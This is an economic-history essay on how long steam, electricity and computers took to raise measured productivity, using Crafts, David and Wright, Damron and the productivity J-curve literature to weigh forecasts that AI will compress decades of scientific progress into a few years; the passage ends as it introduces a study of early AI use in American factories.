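# Diffusion lags of general-purpose technologies and the claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade

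## The question and the terms it needs

A diffusion lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its wide use or measurable economic effect. For electricity and computers, it lasted decades. Power stations began to supply electric light in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not produce a surge in American factory productivity until the 1920s. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked on a similar delay with computers: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David compared the two cases and argued that a major technology requires new facilities and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place.

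Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to have its effects much sooner. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period starts only once "powerful AI" exists, his term for AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and runs in millions of fast copies. More generally, "compressed progress" means many decades' worth of scientific advance within a few years.

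Amodei expects society to change more slowly than science. He lists legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments among the things that will hold AI back, and in a footnote he calls the pace he describes "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb". One reader commented that the essay describes a future "without radical changes in world governments". "Fast technology, slow society" is a short name for views of the future in which science advances rapidly while law, firms, politics and daily life keep roughly their present pace. The name fits Amodei's view only in part, because he also expects the human lifespan to double, which would change daily life.

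Critics doubt that the two speeds can differ so much. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he sees institutional and legal constraints as more binding. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that AI will need decades, not months, to transform most fields, according to the magazine Prospect.

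The evidence so far partly supports both sides. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, cites the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a case of AI speeding up research. It also finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far.

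### From invention to use

An invention is the first working form of a technology or the first proof of a scientific result, such as the improved steam engine that James Watt patented in 1769. Diffusion is the spread of an invention through firms, households and countries, as when cotton mills switched from water wheels to steam. Narayanan and Kapoor put a stage called innovation between the two. The law review site Jotwell applies their scheme to legal practice: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and diffusion is the work of getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals make simple apps with AI, and a later period of adaptation.

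A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, for example, lit homes, drove machinery and made many new appliances possible. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), using the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as their cases. In their account, improvements in the core technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. Much of the gain therefore depends on inventions that other people have yet to make, which is one reason to expect a lag. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to have all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology.

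Complementary investment is the redesign, training, software and new buildings a technology needs before it pays off. A factory owner who bought electric motors, for example, gained most after rearranging the plant around them.

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Economists find it by subtraction:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

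In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts reports that British output grew by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. More capital accounted for 0.90 percentage points of this and more labour for 0.75, which leaves 0.75 points for total factor productivity. This remainder includes the effects of better machines and better-run factories, along with any errors in the other figures. It excludes part of a new technology's effect, because when a mill buys a steam engine, the engine counts as capital, and so does some of its effect on output per worker. Crafts therefore adds the effects through capital and total factor productivity together when he estimates what steam did for growth.

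### Three end points for a lag

A claim that a technology "took forty years" is hard to assess without knowing which end point it uses. Writers on the subject use at least three. First adoption occurs when someone other than the technology's developers starts to use it. Deep use occurs when adopters rely on it for much of the work it could do. Depth of use means how much an adopter uses a technology, as distinct from whether it uses it at all. Measured economic effect comes later still, when the technology makes a visible difference to productivity figures.

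Steam power in Britain shows how far apart these can be. The horsepower figures below are from the historian John Kanefsky, as cited by Crafts, and steam's share is calculated from them.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam as a share of steam, water and wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
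| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

There was hardly any lag to first adoption, since mines were already using engines of Thomas Newcomen's older design before Watt took out his patent. Steam reached parity with water power, a rough marker of deep use in the country as a whole, in 1830, 61 years after the patent. Even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming used almost none.

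The effect on productivity came even later. Crafts estimates that stationary engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution rose to 0.20 points for 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 for 1850–70. These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the growth of industrial towns around better engines, but Crafts thinks those benefits also came mostly after 1850. He puts the lag for steam at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity. The lag for steam is a century if counted to the end of the peak period instead of its beginning. The starting date is also debatable, and counting from Newcomen's engine would make the lags for steam longer.

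Part of the delay was time spent on further invention. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. By 1870 it cost £8 and by 1910 £4, largely because engineers had learned to use high-pressure steam, which required much better boilers. In this sense, later engines transformed British industry, not the ones Watt had patented. If AI speeds up research, it could shorten the part of a lag that consists of unfinished engineering. It is less clear whether faster research could shorten the rest by much.

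The difference between having a technology and using it heavily also helps explain differences in national income. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in how late technologies reached each country account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and that differences in how intensively countries used them account for the divergence during the twentieth. By then, a country could get a new machine fairly early and still fall behind because it used few of them.

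### The S-shaped curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve over time. The classic case is hybrid seed corn in the United States. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve, which has this shape, to the data for each state and crop-reporting district. He could then describe the differences between places with three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. In a later article, Griliches (1960) noted how similar the curves were. Almost everywhere, adoption was slow at first, fastest near the midpoint and slow again towards the end. Farm machines such as combines and corn pickers had followed the same pattern.

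The usual explanation is that people copy one another. Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, stresses the part of informal opinion leaders, whose example others see and hear about. Adoption then gathers speed until few non-adopters remain. In its simplest form the logistic curve comes from one equation, in which *p* is the share of people who have adopted and *γ* (gamma) is the strength of influence:

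d*p*/d*t* = *γp*(1 − *p*)

The rate of adoption depends on the share of people who have already adopted and can be copied, *p*, and the share still to be persuaded, 1 − *p*. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 a year. When 2% of people have adopted, the share rises by about one percentage point a year. At 50% it rises by 12.5 points a year, and at 98% by about one point again.

*Heterogenity and the S-Shaped Diffusion Curve*, a short mathematical note, proves that differences in how keen people are to adopt a technology cannot by themselves produce an S-shaped curve. If each group adopts at its own constant rate, whatever the mix of groups, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, because the keenest people leave the pool first. A slow start requires something that makes adoption more likely as time passes. Influence from earlier adopters will do this, and so can a falling price, which brings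 in users for whom the old price was too high. The history of steam suggests that price mattered a good deal there.

While *p* is small, the logistic equation gives nearly steady exponential growth, so early figures are little help in predicting where adoption will level off. The curve also mainly describes who has adopted a technology. Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito gathered data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries for *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), and found that the spread did not follow a logistic curve when measured by intensity of use. The steam figures show how this can happen. Steam's share of power roughly followed an S-curve and was nearly complete by 1870, but the amount of steam power more than quadrupled over the next 37 years.

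David points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on the growth of total factor productivity only after diffusion has passed the halfway mark. Each further switch to the new method saves the same amount, but from a total cost that earlier switches have already lowered, so the proportional gain keeps growing for a while after adoption has begun to slow. If the new method halves costs and spreads along a logistic curve, the peak comes when about 59% of production has switched. Steam fits this pattern, since it supplied half of British power soon after 1830 but made its largest contribution to growth after 1850. David cautioned against using such patterns as a timetable for computers, because private actions and public policy also shape the path.

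The end points also matter for compressed progress, because "progress" in biology can mean several things. A laboratory finding that explains a cancer is an invention. Eliminating most cancer, which Amodei also expects within his 5 to 10 years, requires companies to make the treatments, regulators to approve them and hospitals to give them to patients. The long lags of steam and electricity are most relevant to getting treatments to patients, and applying them to laboratory work requires a further argument.

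Would slow institutions delay only the use of AI's discoveries, or would they also delay the research AI does, which needs experiments, equipment and human trials? If they would delay the research too, is a future in which technology advances quickly and society changes slowly inconsistent, or only further away than its proponents think?

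## Electrification: forty years from power station to productivity

Economists who expect new technologies to pay off slowly often point to the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of power in American manufacturing, dates the first use of electric motors in factories to about 1883.

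The productivity surge of the 1920s came almost four decades after the first power stations. David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) compares this delay with that of computers. According to Antoine Buteau's summary of the paper, *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach the halfway mark in electrification, and productivity growth accelerated only after that.

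The figures below are from Devine, who takes the two productivity indexes from the economist John Kendrick. Both indexes start from 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. Output per unit of capital had fallen in each of the four previous decades. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

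### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880, a typical factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. Belts connected it to iron or steel "line shafts", which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Belts also passed between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could let fire spread. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Devine cites estimates that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped throughout a room or the whole factory.

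The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms using cheap electricity from a dam upriver. Small workshops could save money too, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. Because the shafts stayed, the switch did little to lower building costs, improve factory layout or reduce stoppages.

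From the early 1890s, some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft, a system known as group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. A firm could now shut down one group while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped one shop instead of the plant. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. Shafts in different shops no longer had to connect, so buildings could take new shapes. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance once they had closed the belt holes between floors.

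Fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% fuel saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

The last step, unit drive, put a motor on each machine and removed the shafting. This ended the friction losses in the shafts and sometimes almost doubled the efficiency with which a plant supplied power to its machines. It also made buildings cheaper, because roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, and a faulty motor stopped only one machine. But unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand.

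The largest gains came from factory layout. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way, and a firm could move a machine or extend a building without halting production. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. David and Wright note that unit drive also made single-storey factories practical, with lighter walls and faster movement of materials.

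In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. He said output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify and were willing to talk about it, so they probably overstate the gain for an average factory. But they show that owners were no longer buying motors mainly to save coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

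### Why unit drive waited until the 1920s

Engineers knew most of these advantages by 1901, yet Devine concludes that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. He had to infer this because no one collected comprehensive figures on which drive systems factories used. His evidence is that engineers were still debating group drive and unit drive in the 1920s, that few machines suited unit drive before the war, and that cheap electricity from power companies arrived late. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes.

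In Antoine Buteau's summary of David's explanation, many plants that ran on steam or water were still profitable, so their owners had little reason to tear them down. The new factory designs spread fastest in growing industries such as tobacco, fabricated metals and electrical machinery, where firms were building new plants anyway. Owners of older plants often added motors but kept the shafts, which gave them more capital without much more output. This is consistent with the fall in output per unit of capital before 1919, though other investment could also have contributed.

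The price of power was another obstacle. American electricity rates did not fall substantially relative to other prices until 1914–17. According to Devine, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they were buying it for 57%. Two inventions made large power stations economical: alternating current, which could travel long distances cheaply, and the steam turbine, which became the main type of generating engine around 1917. David and Wright add that regulation of power companies largely shifted from town governments to the states, which helped the companies raise capital and build regional networks.

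Firms also lacked the experienced architects, electrical engineers and managers needed to design a factory for unit drive. The building trade consisted of many separate firms, so lessons from one project were slow to reach the next. From 1905, the power company Detroit Edison tried to help by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free. Machines had to be redesigned too, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive.

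*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) supports parts of this account, using reports that North Carolina factories made to the state between 1905 and 1926. Outside the textile industry, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories 30 to 70 kilometres away had no such advantage, which suggests that many owners could not buy power even if they wanted it. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than individual owners or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. Access to finance should therefore be added to David's reasons for the delay.

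### Did motors cause the surge?

Much else changed in the 1920s, so the timing alone does not show that electricity caused the acceleration. David therefore tested whether industries that installed more motors also had a larger rise in productivity growth. In his paper *The Dynamo & the Computer*, the growth of motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the five-point acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth. Damron reports that David's paper and a 2019 study by Bakker and colleagues together put electricity's share of the decade's growth at a quarter to a half.

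The surge was also unusually broad. David and Wright find that productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already seen exceptionally fast growth in the previous decade. The capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909, and it fell more in industries that had electrified more. A few unrelated inventions in separate industries would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

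Comparisons between industries can still overstate the effect of electric motors. A growing industry builds new factories, which usually have the latest machines and management as well as the latest motors. All three may raise productivity, so David's estimate of a half may be too high.

David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation and give a large part to the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war stopped this, and new laws then kept the numbers down. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

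In David and Wright's view, these changes and electrification reinforced each other. A fast-moving electric plant was easier to disrupt, so reliable, long-serving workers became more valuable. Unit drive gave individual workers more control over their machines, and they were idle less often because materials arrived on time. Employers increasingly wanted people who could learn new routines quickly, and American high schools were producing many more of them. Henry Ford's assembly methods spread through industry in the same decade and worked better when power reached the machines through wires rather than shafts.

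If the labour market mattered this much, the gains from electricity should have differed between countries. David and Wright compare the United States with Britain and Japan. The table shows their figures for the annual growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing.

| Country | Before | Fast period | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
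| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

British factories electrified later than American ones because Britain had many small power companies and built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. They then caught up quickly, and by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American. As in the United States, manufacturers came to need less capital per unit of output, and in Britain this happened in every industry group. But productivity growth rose much less than in America. Wages had climbed about as fast in both countries between 1913 and 1924, so expensive labour was not enough to produce a surge as large as America's. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of coping with high wages and that American schools suited the new factories better. Britain's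 apprenticeship system was declining, and no new form of technical schooling had replaced it.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it, because Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency. Either could have held back investment in new factories.

Japan's experience was closer to America's. Its cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903 and moved from group drive to unit drive in the 1920s, when Japanese firms began making more small motors. Many small workshops went straight from hand looms to electric ones. By 1930, Japanese manufacturing had electrified more fully than American manufacturing, using entirely borrowed technology. The productivity figures, from the economist Ryoshin Minami, are less certain. David and Wright acknowledge that an older set of estimates shows Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly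 in the 1920s than just before or after. They prefer Minami's because he adjusts for working hours and for how heavily firms used their equipment. If the older estimates are right, Japan does not support their case.

### Critics and later studies

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that, despite the Depression, the most technologically progressive years of the twentieth century in the United States were 1929 to 1941 rather than the 1920s. He estimates that total factor productivity in the private nonfarm economy grew by about 2.3% a year in that period, compared with about 2.0% between 1919 and 1929. He credits a wide range of advances, including industrial research and a better road network that made transport and distribution more efficient.

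Field's and David's arguments are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the economy. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the 1930s. David and Wright report Kendrick's estimates that total factor productivity rose during the 1920s by 76% in manufacturing, but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming. Only 10% of farms had electricity in 1930, according to a figure Damron cites. Field's evidence is therefore consistent with the surge in factory productivity, but it weakens the claim that electrification set off rapid growth throughout the economy. It also makes the choice of end point more important, since the best years for the wider economy came about a decade after the surge in manufacturing began.

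Studies of individual factories raise a different problem for David. Damron followed North Carolina's cotton mills, 5% of which used electricity in 1905 and 83% in 1926. On average, electrified mills had 12% higher total factor productivity than the others. Because better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify, he also compared each mill with itself before and after the change, allowing for trends that affected all mills, and found a gain of 9%. Night shifts and better cloth did not explain the gain, and extra machinery and power explained little of it. Damron concludes that mills gained mainly by rearranging their machines. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also had higher output per worker than those that kept some steam or water power, as one would expect from David's account of half-converted factories.

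The output data start in 1912, so the mills that converted saw gains within fourteen years rather than forty. But a gain of 9% is far too small to explain productivity growth in the 1920s. The electric share of factory drive rose by 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If every factory that switched had gained 9%, manufacturing productivity would have risen by a little over 2% in the decade, but it rose by more than 65%.

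Several things could narrow this gap. Damron's data record only whether a mill had electricity, so they don't show when a mill moved from group drive to unit drive. His 9% comes from existing mills that switched to electricity, and a new factory designed around motors could gain more. The estimate also leaves out any gains from cheaper machinery or better methods that helped every mill. Textiles may be atypical too. In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than the rest, although part of that difference reflects which firms chose to electrify. Even so, the arithmetic shows that replacing steam with electricity was a small part of the surge. If electricity accounted for a quarter or a half of it, the later move to unit drive and the reorganisation of factories must have mattered much more than replacing steam did. There are no direct national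 figures on how many factories made that move.

Two other studies use differences in access to hydroelectric power to separate the effects of electricity from those of local prosperity. Damron reports that Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, found higher productivity and more capital per worker among energy-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* estimates that the average expansion of high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940 raised the share of machine operatives in a county's workforce by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points. Electricity could evidently change a local economy when the lines arrived, regardless of the national trend. The estimate covers the full thirty years, so it does not show how much of the change came before 1920.

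### How much of the forty-year lag survives

Forty years is a fair estimate of the time between the opening of America's first central power station, at Pearl Street, and the surge in the country's manufacturing productivity. The surge began around 1919, 37 years after the station opened, and lasted about a decade. The diffusion lag is very different if measured to other end points. Factories were using motors within about a year of the opening. Homes took longer, and the share with electric light reached 78.7% only in 1940, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

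As with steam, the technology was unfinished for much of the delay. Frank Sprague's first reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared in 1885, and the alternating-current motor that later suited unit drive went on sale in 1892. Purchased power became cheap only in 1914–17. The productivity surge came within about five years of that, even with a war in between. David and Wright think the war may have delayed investment in unit drive and so left more catching up for the 1920s. If so, part of the American lag was an accident of timing that need not recur with another technology.

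Countries that electrified later waited less time for productivity gains. Japan's decade of fast growth began about 17 years after its cotton spinners are known to have used electric motors, if Minami's figures are right. Japanese firms could buy or copy motors that Americans and Europeans had spent decades improving, and many of them had no steam-powered factory to replace.

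## Computers, the productivity paradox and the J-curve

When Robert Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, American productivity had been growing slowly for fourteen years. From the late 1940s to 1973, output per hour in the business sector rose by more than 3% a year. For the next two decades it rose about half as fast, although companies were buying computers throughout. Solow complained that a supposed technological revolution had been accompanied by "a slowing-down of productivity growth, not by a step up". Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

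Productivity growth picked up eight years later. Output per hour again grew by roughly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, then slowed once more. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), puts total factor productivity growth at 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40% from 2005 to 2017. If the faster rate had continued, the American economy would have been about 17% larger at the end of 2017 with the same workers and equipment.

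The length of the diffusion lag before this surge depends on which computer one counts from. The U.S. Census Bureau took delivery of the UNIVAC I, an early commercial machine, in 1951, 44 years before the surge began. Intel's first microprocessor came 24 years before the surge, and the IBM personal computer 14 years before. The popular comparison with electricity's forty years therefore holds only if the lag is measured from room-sized machines that few firms could afford.

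### Rival explanations

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that the productivity paradox needed little explanation. Computers were common in offices but made up only about 2% of the country's capital stock. In the formula for total factor productivity, an input that earns 1% of national income and grows by 20% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to growth.

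This explanation held up when computer investment boomed in the late 1990s. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in output per hour to information technology, counting both its use and better methods of making computers. But their method assumes that computers earn a normal return, so it cannot show whether they bring extra benefits by improving how firms are run.

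Other economists blamed the statistics. Banks and insurers bought many of the computers, and their output is hard to count. For example, a cash machine that works at night improves service for customers, but the national accounts may record no extra output. Such errors can explain a slowdown only if they became larger when growth slowed, because a constant error lowers measured productivity without changing its growth rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Syverson, in a separate study of the slowdown after 2004, concluded that uncounted benefits from digital products were probably too small to account for it.

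Measurement errors may also have exaggerated the surge. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) cite evidence that about one-eighth of the pickup in labour productivity growth after 1995, and one-fifth of that in total factor productivity growth, came from errors in measuring import and export prices. Cheaper imports can look like more efficient production at home if statisticians miss the fall in price.

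A third group of economists thought computers raised productivity only after firms had reorganised around them, as factories had done with electric motors. The best evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in each firm's computer capital with changes in its productivity. Computers contributed about as much as their cost would suggest when changes were measured over one year, but up to five times as much when they were measured over five to seven years.

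Brynjolfsson and Hitt interpret the larger long-run gain as a return on both the computers and the changes firms made to how they worked in the intervening years. Errors in the computer figures blur one-year changes more than seven-year changes, so the estimate could rise with the interval even if the true effect did not. Still, a fivefold rise is large. The length of the delay suggests that a firm needed five years or more to get the full benefit of a computer system, which is well short of forty.

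### Robert Gordon's objection

The economist Robert Gordon rejects the idea that large gains from computers were merely delayed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that computers were less important than the inventions that spread in the century before 1970. Running water, electricity, cars and washing machines changed how people ate, travelled, kept warm and spent their days. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, which make up a smaller part of life and the economy.

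In 2000, while the surge was still under way, Gordon argued that productivity had accelerated in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, with little sign of faster progress in the rest of the economy. The surge then spread more widely, particularly into retail and wholesale trade. Gordon later accepted that there had been a real but temporary gain as offices replaced paper, typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, a change that was mostly complete by about 2004. The fast growth lasted a decade, compared with the half-century from 1920 to 1970 in which electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity.

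The surge that began in 1995 shows that Solow's remark was premature and supports the economists who had urged patience. The slowdown after 2004 supports Gordon. If reorganisation were the main obstacle, we would expect further gains as more firms learned to use computers and the internet, but growth fell to a quarter of its previous rate. Weak demand may also have contributed, as the economist Larry Summers argued after the financial crisis, but the slowdown began before the crisis.

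### How the productivity J-curve works

The productivity J-curve combines the arguments about reorganisation and measurement. Much of the complementary investment in a new technology, such as staff training, creates lasting assets that economists call intangible, but the national accounts treat most of it as a running cost. While firms are building these assets, they seem to get less output from the same workers and machines, and once the assets start to earn a return, they seem to get more. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and then rises above it, roughly tracing a J on a graph.

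Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured growth. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

measured growth − true growth = (*rK*/*Y*) × *k* − (*zI*/*Y*) × *i*

Both growth rates on the left refer to total factor productivity. On the right:

- *Y* is the value of output.
- *K* is the stock of uncounted assets, and *r* is what each unit of them earns in a year.
- *I* is the quantity of new uncounted assets that firms build in the year, and *z* is the cost of each unit.
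- *k* is the growth rate of the stock *K*.
- *i* is the growth rate of the investment *I*.

The second term is larger at first because investment in the uncounted assets grows quickly while the stock is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the larger stock continues to raise output, and measured growth is too high. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate and the two shares of output are equal, the error disappears, even if firms are still investing heavily.

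Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. It starts moving some workers from making goods to redesigning the business. Each unit of this hidden investment costs 1, lasts indefinitely and earns 0.25 a year, starting the year after the firm makes it.

| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden assets at start of year | Return on hidden assets | Measured output |
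|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 93 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 95 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 101 |
| 5 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 106 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 106 |

Measured output is 100, minus the hidden investment, plus the return on the hidden assets. Because the counted inputs never change, measured productivity follows the same path. It falls by 7% in two years and ends 6% above its starting point.

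True productivity stays at 100 throughout. In year 2, the firm makes goods worth 93 and hidden assets worth 8, a total of 101. Of that, 1 comes from the assets it built in year 1, which leaves 100. Between years 3 and 4, the return on hidden assets rises by 2 and hidden investment falls by 4, so measured output rises by 6, from 95 to 101. This rise comes from the return on earlier spending and from moving workers back to making goods, not from the firm becoming more inventive.

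The dip can therefore be a good investment, but the return takes time, and this firm does not recover the goods it gave up until year 7. A reader of the national accounts would also wrongly conclude that the technology had made the firm worse in year 2 and its methods much better in year 5.

### Estimates for software and computer hardware

Company accounts don't show the amount of hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets cost, the difference may be the value of unrecorded training, software and organisation. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. For research and development, the 2018 paper finds only $2 to $3 of market value per dollar.

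A high ratio matters only when investment is growing faster than the existing stock. For a single type of asset, the understatement of productivity growth is:

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *m* is the market value per dollar of the asset, *s* is recorded investment in the asset as a share of output, and *i* and *k* are now the growth rates of investment in that asset and of its stock. If *m* is 10, *s* is 2% and investment is growing 5 percentage points faster than the stock, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.9 points a year. Spending on research and development has grown steadily for decades, so *i* and *k* are close and the error is negligible. Software investment grew much faster than the software stock from the 1990s onwards, so the error for software is large.

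The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimates that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures once hidden investment related to software and computer hardware is counted. The working paper had put the gap at 22%, which included a negligible effect from research and development. The difference between the versions shows how sensitive the estimate is. The 2018 calculations assumed an *m* of 10 for software and hardware, based on the earlier study rather than new data, and smaller values gave smaller gaps.

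Stock prices are also an imperfect guide to hidden assets. Investors may value a company at more than its equipment is worth because it faces little competition, or because they are too optimistic. Either would make *m* too high, and the method would count monopoly profits or a bubble as investment in better ways of working.

Even if the estimates are right, they do not explain why growth slowed after 2004. The adjustment raises growth in both periods, and by more in the earlier one:

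| Growth of total factor productivity | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official method | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| With hidden investment | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 points |

Therefore, if the ratio of hidden to recorded investment stayed constant, the slowdown is larger after the correction, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The J-curve is a reason to think that the level of American productivity is higher than measured, but it does little to rebut Gordon's claim that progress slowed after the first wave of computerisation.

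International evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the stock-price method to listed firms in five countries, using data from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by up to 1.6 points when the study also counted research and organisational investment. The errors for France, Germany, Japan and Britain were much smaller. The figures for individual countries are rough because, where a country's estimate implied an implausible negative amount of hidden investment, the study replaced it with a pooled estimate from all five.

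All five countries had slow productivity growth in the 2010s, but only one had large hidden investment, so a J-curve cannot be the main cause of the slowdown they shared. Bounfour and colleagues are more hopeful about the United States, where output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. They attribute the faster growth to earlier digital investment. They may be right, but the pandemic also changed which businesses survived and whom they employed, and data from one country are not enough to separate the two effects.

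### Early AI in American factories

National figures reflect many causes, so following individual businesses as they adopt a technology is a better test. McElheran, Yang and colleagues did this in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using two confidential U.S. Census Bureau datasets. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and includes later growth figures for those that survived to 2021.

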